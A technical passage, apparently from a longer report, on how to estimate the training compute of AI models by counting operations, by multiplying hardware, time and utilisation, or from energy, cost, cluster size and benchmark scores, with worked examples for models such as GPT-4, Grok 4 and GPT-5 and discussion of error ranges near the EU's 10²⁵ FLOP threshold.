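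### Apertus and Beam

Apertus 70B is the predecessor of the larger model that Xu and colleagues describe. Its developers at Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre disclosed the inputs for both methods. *Apertus* (2025) reports 15 trillion training tokens, 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around six million GPU-hours. The 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and attention probably accounts for most of the 7% difference.

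The six million GPU-hours imply a utilisation of 32%, but the developers say the hours are an underestimate because they leave out loading the model, early performance problems, failures and downtime. They estimate that repeating the run, with these overheads, would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which implies a utilisation of 21%. An outsider who assumed 30% utilisation would get 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from six million GPU-hours and 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 8.8 million. The second estimate is close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

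Measurements on the successor support the range. Xu and colleagues report an MFU of 20% to 33% for the 70-billion-parameter model and note that a power limit of 660 watts per module keeps the chips below their nominal peak.

Reflection's model Beam has the lowest implied utilisation of the five, 12.8%. Multiplying its average MFU by the share of time spent on useful steps gives 13.9%, about 8% more. The difference may come from 1.7 days of the 21.9-day run when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Excluding those days raises the implied utilisation to about 13.9% as well. The match could be partly luck, because Reflection rounds the MFU to a whole percentage point, and that rounding alone leaves an uncertainty of 3%.

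### Comparisons across many models

Epoch AI calculated both estimates for a few models in its 2022 guide and found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues present a larger comparison of 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and the fit between them had an R² of 0.897, where 1 is a perfect fit. They conclude that the two methods give similar results when all the information is available, and cite Epoch AI's guide for the claim that the methods differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses.

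Their own comparison contradicts that limit, assuming the ratio is always the larger estimate divided by the smaller one and so can't be below 1. If every ratio were between 1 and 2 and the average were 1.4, the standard deviation could be at most 0.49, with 40% of the models at 2 and the rest at 1. The standard deviation was 0.68, so the two estimates for at least one model differed by more than a factor of two.

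The ratio might instead be one method's estimate divided by the other's, so it could be below 1. All 23 models could then be within a factor of two only if nearly all of their ratios were close to either 0.5 or 2. If the ratios were spread more naturally, with the same average and standard deviation, nearly a fifth of the models would be outside that range.

The R² is a poor measure of how closely the two methods agree on individual models. Training compute varies by many orders of magnitude, so the two estimates can correlate strongly across a dataset and still differ substantially for each model. For example, if the logarithms of the models' compute have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, an R² of 0.897 is consistent with estimates that typically differ by a factor of two. If the fit used raw compute instead of its logarithm, a few of the largest models could largely determine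 the result.

The sample is also limited to models whose developers disclosed enough information for both calculations, and those developers probably keep better records than most. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to closed models, for which an estimator may have to guess the number of chips as well as the utilisation.

Even within this group, the two estimates may share inputs. If the hardware estimate uses the developer's MFU, agreement mostly confirms that the developer's own figures fit together. A better test would fix the utilisation in advance. For the five models above, a utilisation of 35% gives these results:

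| Model | Hardware estimate ÷ operation count |
|---|---|
| Large Transformer (2017) | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (16-bit / 8-bit peak) | 1.01 / 2.02 |
| Apertus 70B (main run / with overheads) | 1.11 / 1.64 |
| Beam | 2.74 |

Five models are too few for a reliable average, but every result above 1.2 involves either peak 8-bit throughput or chip-hours that include interruptions and other overheads. Both are common in recent runs, so the close agreement in Epoch AI's 2022 comparison may no longer be typical.

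### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate both estimates and use their harmonic mean as the final figure. For estimates A and B, this is 2AB ÷ (A + B). It is always closer to the smaller estimate, and it is lower than the geometric mean, √(AB), the more usual choice for quantities that vary by factors.

The choice of average can decide whether a model passes a threshold. If the operation count is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the hardware estimate is 7 × 10²⁴, the harmonic mean is 9.5 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's higher threshold, while the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it. A developer could therefore avoid the threshold by assuming a low utilisation. That possibility fits poorly with another of the same study's recommendations, which is to use the peak of the smallest number format because overestimating is safer for a regulator.

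Taking either average helps when the two estimates have independent errors of similar size, but an operation count from known parameters and tokens is usually much more accurate than an estimate with an assumed utilisation. For the 2017 Transformer, the harmonic mean of the count and the paper's figure is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 40% above the count. The large gap between the two estimates exposed the missing utilisation factor, which an average would have hidden. It is better to find the cause of the gap, report the more accurate estimate and give the other one next to it.

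### Which route to prefer

Epoch AI prefers operation counting when enough information is available, because hardware estimates typically require an assumption about utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* also calls counting "more precise and often preferable", but accepts the hardware method for first assessments and narrowing down which models need a closer look.

The Forum would allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. A hardware estimate that relies on an assumed utilisation can rarely meet that standard. If the true utilisation is 40%, assuming 42% is enough to make the estimate 5% too high.

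Erben and colleagues primarily recommend the hardware method for regulators. They give several reasons:

- **Simplicity.** The formula stays the same for every architecture, while a detailed count requires the regulator to understand each stage of training.
- **Coverage.** Chip-hours include unusual techniques, such as the search that AlphaGo Zero used to choose its moves, without a separate formula for each one.
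- **Confidentiality.** Developers often regard the architecture and the size of the training data as trade secrets, but are less protective of their hardware figures.
- **Verification.** A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it already keeps such records for billing.

The hardware-and-time method's broad coverage becomes a drawback when the rules count some techniques and leave out others. Erben and colleagues accept that only operation counting can then separate the compute used by each group.

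The confidentiality argument is weaker than it looks, because the formula still needs a utilisation figure. If the developer supplies an MFU, the regulator can't check it without the parameters and tokens that the developer wanted to keep secret. A cloud provider can confirm the chip-hours, which, multiplied by the peak speed, give an upper limit on the compute. If utilisation could be anywhere between 20% and 60%, the range Erben and colleagues give, the highest estimate is three times the lowest.

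*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian language model, uses the hardware method to classify the model under the EU's rules. Its developers multiplied the measured speed in each stage by the GPU-hours and added up the results. The total was 5.7 × 10²² FLOP over about 250,000 A100-hours, or 20% of what the GPUs could have done at peak speed. The same GPU-hours would reach the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP only at 36% utilisation. Many dense models achieve that utilisation, so the classification depends on the measured speeds, and a count of the operations would be a useful check on them.

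The report also gives about 2,000 GPU-hours for a long-context stage that took about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, which would be over 10,000 GPU-hours if all 512 ran throughout. Fewer GPUs may have been running for much of the stage, and even the higher figure would add only about 3% to the total hours. A discrepancy of the same proportion could matter in a larger stage.

Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues prefer different methods mainly because they have different users in mind. An outsider who knows the parameters and tokens should count operations, since nobody outside the company can measure utilisation. A regulator that can demand logs has good reason to ask for chip-hours, but it should also ask for the parameters and tokens, because comparing the two estimates is more informative than either alone. Erben and colleagues themselves suggest requiring both.

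It is less clear how much disagreement should raise suspicion. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Many cases would fall between the two. If a developer achieved 35% utilisation but reported only a third of its training tokens, the implied utilisation would be 12%. That is close to Beam's 12.8%, which Reflection explains with detailed records of interruptions and slow restarts. A low implied utilisation is a reason to ask for such records, but it isn't proof that a developer has understated its compute.

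### Energy as another check

Chips use more power when they do more arithmetic, so energy use offers another way to estimate training compute. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested this on two connected V100 GPUs, using the formula

FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per FLOP.

The researcher ran small transformer training jobs in 88 configurations, ten times each, and used PyTorch's FlopCounterMode to get the true operation counts. They used a random two thirds of the configurations to set the constants in the formula and the rest to test it, and repeated this split 200 times.

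| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory traffic and traffic between the GPUs | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all the measurements | 10.4% |

Adding the data traffic made the formula less accurate, so anyone who has access only to power meters can do without it. A median error of 10% to 13% is smaller than the error from a typical guess at utilisation.

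The conditions were favourable, however, because the researcher set the constants on the same two GPUs, with the same training program and known operation counts. All the jobs used FP16, so the experiment didn't test how well the method handles a run in an unknown format. The researcher also kept only configurations in which the monitoring tool showed the GPUs were active at least 80% of the time. Even so, the three-input formula's estimates were off by more than 20% for many configurations. To use the method on a large cluster of newer chips, someone would have to set the constants again by running jobs of known size on that hardware.

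Without such tests, an outsider can still use energy to estimate chip-hours, and then multiply by the peak speed and an assumed utilisation. The energy figure may cover more than the chips. For servers with several GPUs, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and, for 2025, by another 1.08 for cooling and other uses in the data centre. An H100 with a rated power of 700 watts therefore accounts for

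700 × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 1,380 watts.

Suppose a data centre used 10 GWh for a training run on H100s. Dividing by 1,380 watts gives 7.2 million chip-hours and, at 35% utilisation, about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 700 watts gives nearly twice as much, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which, unlike the first estimate, exceeds the EU's threshold. Both estimates assume that the equipment draws its full rated power. If it drew less, the same energy would correspond to more chip-hours.

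The EU's AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this figure to infer how long the hardware ran. The inferred time is an independent check only if the developer metered the energy. The 5 GWh in *Apertus*, for example, is the product of 4,096 GPUs, 90 days and an assumed 560 watts per GPU, so dividing it by 560 watts just returns the 8.8 million GPU-hours used to calculate it.

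The energy figure for GPT-3 is even less suitable as a check. *MLSYSIM* cites about 1,287 MWh, which Patterson and colleagues published in 2021. They calculated the running time from GPT-3's operation count and the speed of each V100, then multiplied it by the power per chip and a factor for the data centre. Converting that energy back into FLOP with the same assumptions would give the original count, even if that count were wrong.

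## Stating a range, and estimating models with little disclosure

Estimates of training compute are products of several uncertain numbers, so their errors multiply, and a range such as "a factor of two either way" describes the uncertainty better than plus or minus a fixed number of FLOP. Errors can also cancel, as when an estimator assumes 50% too many chips and two thirds of the true utilisation.

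### How errors combine

Taking logarithms turns the hardware formula into a sum:

log(compute) = log(chips) + log(time) + log(peak) + log(utilisation).

If the errors in these terms are independent, their variances add up. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. In practice, estimators often start from 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Suppose the interval for each input runs from its central value divided by k to its central value times k. The interval for the product is then a factor of K either way, where

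(log K)² = (log k₁)² + (log k₂)² + (log k₃)² + …

This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 rather than 4, because the two errors are unlikely to both be large and in the same direction.

Squaring makes the largest uncertainty dominate. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 1.2, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3.05. Knowing the second input exactly would barely improve the estimate.

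### GPT-4

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an AI news publication, cites leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. A utilisation of 34% is a reasonable assumption, since the Megatron-LM models reached about 32% to 39% on the same chip. With 95 days, the estimate is

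25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how uncertainty in the number of days, the number of chips and the utilisation affects the estimated compute. The range for the days comes from the leak, while the ranges for the chips and the utilisation are assumptions. All three are treated as 90% intervals.

| Input | Central value | Range | Factor either way | Share of the variance |
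|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 20,800 to 30,000 | 1.20 | 26% |
| Days | 95 | 90 to 100 | 1.05 | 2% |
| Utilisation | 34% | 25% to 46% | 1.36 | 72% |
| Training compute | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.43 | — |

Multiplying all the low values gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, and multiplying all the high values gives 3.7 × 10²⁵. That range is too wide for a 90% interval, because its ends are reached only if all three errors go in the same direction. Knowing the exact dates would barely reduce the uncertainty, but knowing the utilisation would cut it from a factor of 1.43 to 1.21.

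Even the lowest of these values is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the calculation depends on the leak being broadly correct. If the leaked figures describe a different run or a different model, the true value could be far outside the range.

### When errors are not independent

For two inputs with correlated errors, the formula has another term:

(log K)² = (log k₁)² + (log k₂)² + 2ρ × log k₁ × log k₂.

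Here ρ is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of 4 when ρ is 1, and the errors cancel completely when ρ is −1.

Errors in the inputs are often positively correlated when an estimator derives one input from another. For example, if the amount of training data is unknown and the estimator assumes 20 tokens per parameter, the estimated compute for a model with N parameters is 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. A factor of 2 error in the number of parameters then becomes a factor of 4 error in the compute. Errors can also be correlated when several inputs come from a single leak.

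An estimate can be more precise than its inputs when their errors are negatively correlated. If a cloud bill shows the total chip-hours but not the number of chips or days, an estimator who guesses too many chips will guess too few days, and the product will still be right. Errors in peak speed and utilisation also tend to offset each other, because a run in FP8 has twice the peak speed of one in BF16 but usually a lower utilisation.

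Estimates for different models can also share an error. If an estimator assumes a utilisation of 35% for ten models that averaged 25%, the estimates will be about 40% too high on average. Adding more models with the same assumption doesn't reduce this error. The growth rate from one model to the next may still be right, since an error by a constant factor cancels out in the ratio.

The rule for combining factors works only for products. When an estimate is the sum of several stages, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning, simulating the uncertainty is easier. A program draws a random value for each input from that input's range, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

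### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives most entries in its database one of three grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval:

| Grade | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | Several details are ambiguous, as with Med-BERT's number format |
| Speculative | A factor of about 31 | The estimate relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs |

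Speculative entries may rely on leaks, benchmark scores or partial information about the hardware, according to Epoch AI. Some developers give details too vague to narrow the range much, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

A grade covers a model's training compute, number of parameters and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the three. A model with a well-established compute figure can therefore have a poor grade if its parameter count or dataset size is uncertain. Empty fields don't affect the grade, so a model can also have a good grade with no compute figure.

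The grades are also coarse. In its documentation, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, the interval for that grade would run from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and leave a 36% chance that GPT-4 was below 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet Epoch AI includes GPT-4 in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, where it labels the estimate "low-precision" rather than "speculative". For a well-studied model, a range calculated from the inputs is more informative than the grade.

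### Permitted margins

Three other percentages appear in guidance on training compute, and each applies to something different:

| Source | Margin | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | The overall error of a developer's estimate |
| Frontier Model Forum | 5% | The combined effect of approximations, such as ignoring normalisation |
| Erben and colleagues | 20% | The combined compute of techniques that a developer need not track in detail |

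The European Commission asks for an error margin of no more than 30% of the reported estimate, "in the providers' best judgement". This margin allows for estimates made before training is complete. The Commission also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

Erben and colleagues derived their 20% figure from the average gap between operation counts and hardware estimates, which is a factor of 1.4. The geometric mean of two estimates that far apart differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, which they rounded up. They use the geometric mean in their main text but recommend the harmonic mean in their annex. They argue that omissions below 20% can't be distinguished from measurement noise.

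A weakness of that argument is that an omission always makes the total too low, whereas measurement errors can go in either direction. A developer who leaves out 20% of the compute reports 80% of the true total, so the true total is 25% above the reported figure. This uses up most of the Commission's 30% margin, so the estimate of the compute that was counted can be at most about 4% too low.

The distance between 1.18 and 1 also measures only how far each estimate is from their average. If both estimates share a wrong input, the average can be much further from the truth.

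### Precision near a threshold

Suppose the central estimate for a model is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 20% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The chance that the true value is above the threshold depends on the width of the interval. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. For an interval that extends a factor of 3 either way, one standard deviation is therefore ln 3 ÷ 1.645 = 0.67. The threshold is ln(10 ÷ 8) = 0.22 above the estimate, or a third of a standard deviation, so the chance that the true value exceeds it is 37%.

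| 90% interval | Chance that the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP | Central estimate at which the chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (a factor of 1.3) | 8% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| A factor of 3 | 37% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A factor of 10 | 44% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| A factor of 31 | 46% | 3.2 × 10²³ |

As the interval widens, the chance approaches 50%. With an estimate in Epoch AI's best grade, we can be reasonably confident that a model is below the threshold only if the central value is at most a third of the threshold. The first row uses the Commission's 30% as a 90% interval, although the Commission doesn't attach a probability to it.

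### Cluster size and duration: GPT-4.5

When a developer discloses neither the architecture nor the chip-hours, outsiders can sometimes identify the data centre. To estimate what GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost to train, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated the cluster's size from satellite images and another analyst's estimate, and thought training probably ran from May to September 2024.

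The resulting ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. They run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so they are 80% intervals. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours. With the same utilisation as for GPT-4, 34%, the result is

(185 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If 25% to 46% is also an 80% interval for utilisation, the compute is uncertain by a factor of 1.9 either way, from 1.2 to 4.2 × 10²⁶. More than half of the variance comes from the number of chips. Satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment indicate how many chips a site could hold, but not how many were used to train one model or whether the cluster was still growing during the run.

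Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, less than a third of this result. That figure appears to come from benchmark scores, which underestimate the compute of a model that performs worse than expected for its compute. Many observers found GPT-4.5 disappointing. The estimate from the cluster is probably more accurate, but the gap shows how much an estimate for a closed model can depend on the method.

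### Spending: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Executives sometimes mention what a model cost. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest is the usual hardware formula:

spending ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak × utilisation.

Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵. At $2 per H100-hour and a utilisation of 35%, the central estimate corresponds to about $55 million:

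(55 × 10⁶) ÷ 2 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.35 = 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The top of the range is hard to reach with the same wording, because it would take $90 million, a low price of $1.50 per hour and a utilisation of about 47%. The bottom takes only $18 million at the original price and utilisation. Reaching the EU's threshold at that price and utilisation costs about $16 million, so even a vague phrase such as "a few tens of millions" suggests that the model is above it.

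The estimate depends heavily on what the speaker meant by the cost of training. That cost may cover only the final run or also failed attempts, and it may include reinforcement learning, which yields fewer FLOP per dollar. A developer that owns its chips or has a long-term contract may pay much less per hour than the market price. Anthropic may also have used chips other than H100s, with a different price per FLOP.

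Small differences in price matter for models near the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using its known cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. If Mistral had paid 10% more per chip-hour, the estimate would have been 10²⁵ FLOP.

The range is even wider without a statement about cost. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million for the cost of training Hailuo 02, a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax. It defends its median of $18 million partly by noting that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Revenue is weak evidence of training cost, since a model that was cheap to train can sell well.

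### Comparisons with earlier models: Grok 4

Developers who don't disclose a model's training compute may still say how it compares with another model's. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. That is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is right. The range calculated above for GPT-4 gives 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2.5, and the EU's threshold falls within those bounds. Epoch AI estimated 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP because Inflection AI had reported that much for the older Inflection-2, which performed worse. This assumes that the better model can't have used less compute.

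Errors build up when an estimate relies on a chain of comparisons. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from an estimate of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then assumed that Anthropic had scaled up since and that Opus 4 was larger than Sonnet 4. It concluded that Opus 4 "probably" took 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and recorded 1.5 × 10²⁶.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, by starting from what was known about Grok 3's training and making assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, and its database gives 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

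Reinforcement learning causes most of the difficulty. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for this stage as it had for Grok 3. xAI also presented the stage as equal in scale to pre-training, but analysts disagree about whether "equal" referred to FLOP or chip time.

The two readings differ because reinforcement learning usually has lower utilisation. Some analysts put it at about a fifth of the pre-training level, based on xAI charging five times as much for Grok 4's output tokens as for its input tokens. Processing input uses the chips much as pre-training does, while generating output resembles reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, since prices also reflect profit margins and competition.

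Suppose pre-training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what 100,000 H100s can do in three months at 40% utilisation:

| Reading | Reinforcement learning, FLOP | Total, FLOP | Time for reinforcement learning on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 15 months |
| Equal chip time | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 3 months |

Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. Fifteen months of reinforcement learning would not fit into that period, even with twice as many chips. Chip time is therefore the more plausible reading, unless xAI's utilisation was much higher than a fifth of the pre-training level.

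Epoch AI's two figures for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours and 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, are also hard to reconcile. At their BF16 peak, H100s would do 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the compute figure implies a utilisation of 57%. That would be very high even for pre-training alone. The figures fit better if xAI trained mostly in FP8, where the implied utilisation is 29%, or if the true number of chip-hours was higher.

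Taking the chip-hours as correct gives lower totals. If pre-training ran at 35% of the BF16 peak and reinforcement learning at 7%, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the two stages used equal chip time. It is 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they used equal FLOP, because reinforcement learning then takes up five sixths of the chip-hours. The equal-FLOP reading therefore gives the lower total when the chip-hours are fixed, although it gives the higher total when pre-training compute is fixed.

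Published claims cover a similarly wide range. Transformer reports that some people suggest xAI has completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls this dubious and mentions other estimates closer to 10²⁶. All the values are at least ten times the EU's threshold, but the lowest is right at California's.

### Assumed size and data: GPT-5

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, there is no widely reported cluster or cost. An outsider can still use operation counting with assumed inputs:

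6 × active parameters × tokens × (1 + reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training).

The price and speed of a model give a rough idea of how many active parameters it has, since larger models cost more to run. Openly documented models suggest how much data a developer might use. The ranges below are illustrative because OpenAI has disclosed none of these inputs.

| Input | Low | High | Factor either way |
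|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 200 billion | 2.0 |
| Tokens | 30 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, share of pre-training | 10% | 100% | 1.3 |

The last factor is small because even the highest share only doubles the total. If the errors are independent, the estimate is 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ (a factor of 2.6 either way). Combining all the low values gives 9.9 × 10²⁴, and combining all the high ones gives 2.4 × 10²⁶.

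The database entry for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well within this range. Very different models would give the same total. A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, would match it exactly if reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as pre-training. So would a model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 27.5 trillion tokens, if reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training. Agreement with the total therefore doesn't confirm any of the inputs.

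Assumptions about reinforcement learning's share of training compute have changed quickly. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI assumed that this stage took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model, little enough that an estimator could almost ignore it.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. New reasoning techniques had made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, and competition left OpenAI little time to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

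The individual entries don't show GPT-4.5 using more training compute than GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP given for GPT-4.5 in the older list. GPT-4.5 ranks higher only if its estimate is closer to the 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP calculated from its cluster. Comparing two models is risky when their estimates come from different methods, even if both estimates are in the same organisation's data.

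### Benchmark scores

If nothing is known about a model's training, its test results still give some information, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models with known training compute on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the compute.
3. Use each curve in reverse to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score.
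4. Take the median of the results.

An S-shaped curve of score against compute is flat near the top, so high scores are hard to convert into compute estimates. Suppose ten times as much compute raises a score from 50% to 90%. A rise from 50% to 52% then corresponds to 9% more compute, but a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to more than three times as much. A few mislabelled questions could change a score by two points.

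Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | True compute, FLOP | Estimate, FLOP | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
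| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The method wrongly put Qwen2.5 72B above the EU's threshold. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the method made the same error for a Llama 3 model, estimating 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true value was 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These two models were the test cases closest to the threshold.

Better training methods bias the estimates upward, because a newer model that reaches a given score with less compute will look as if it had used more. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not apply them to Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model, because the result would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how much text they generate before answering.

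Estimates derived from benchmark scores also can't be used as evidence in a study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because they are calculated by assuming a relationship between the two. Epoch AI marks these estimates so that researchers can exclude them.

Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them by eye and by user preferences. Meta had reported training Movie Gen with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 produced better videos, and both companies had more chips available, so Epoch AI judged that both models probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it gave no specific estimate for either.

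Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use benchmarks to find developers who understate their compute. Regulators would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Because compute estimates from benchmarks can be off by a factor of five, this method could reveal only large understatements. It would also flag honest developers who had found a more efficient way to train.

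### Frontier models of 2026

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. It labels nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative estimates have no number, only a judgement that the model is probably above the threshold. Another 22 models might be above it.

For newer models, even rough numbers are rare. A table that Epoch AI published with an analysis of GPT-4's long lead on its capability index includes models released up to June 2026:

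| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None | Likely |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | None | Likely |
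| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | None | Unverified |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | None | Confident |

The "Confident" grade next to Claude Fable 5 can't refer to its training compute, because that field is empty. Claude Opus 4 had an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ in the mid-2025 list, but it has none in this table, and its grade is "Unknown".

The two 2026 models with compute figures, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are both Chinese models with downloadable weights. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the EU's threshold. With an interval of a factor of 10, the chance that the model is above the threshold is 49%, and it would still be 42% if the estimate were accurate to 30%. Reinforcement learning would also put the model above the threshold if the entry excludes that stage and it added slightly more than 3% to the compute.

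Gaps in the data affect any claim about which model used the most training compute. Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known training run, but the later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no estimates and may well have used more. Estimates are also missing for older models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 have a compute figure.

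When a model has no compute estimate, its developer's total number of chips still sets an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use. Such limits are loose. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If all of them had been H100s and had trained a single model for 90 days at 35% utilisation, they would have done 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 20 times the estimate for GPT-5.
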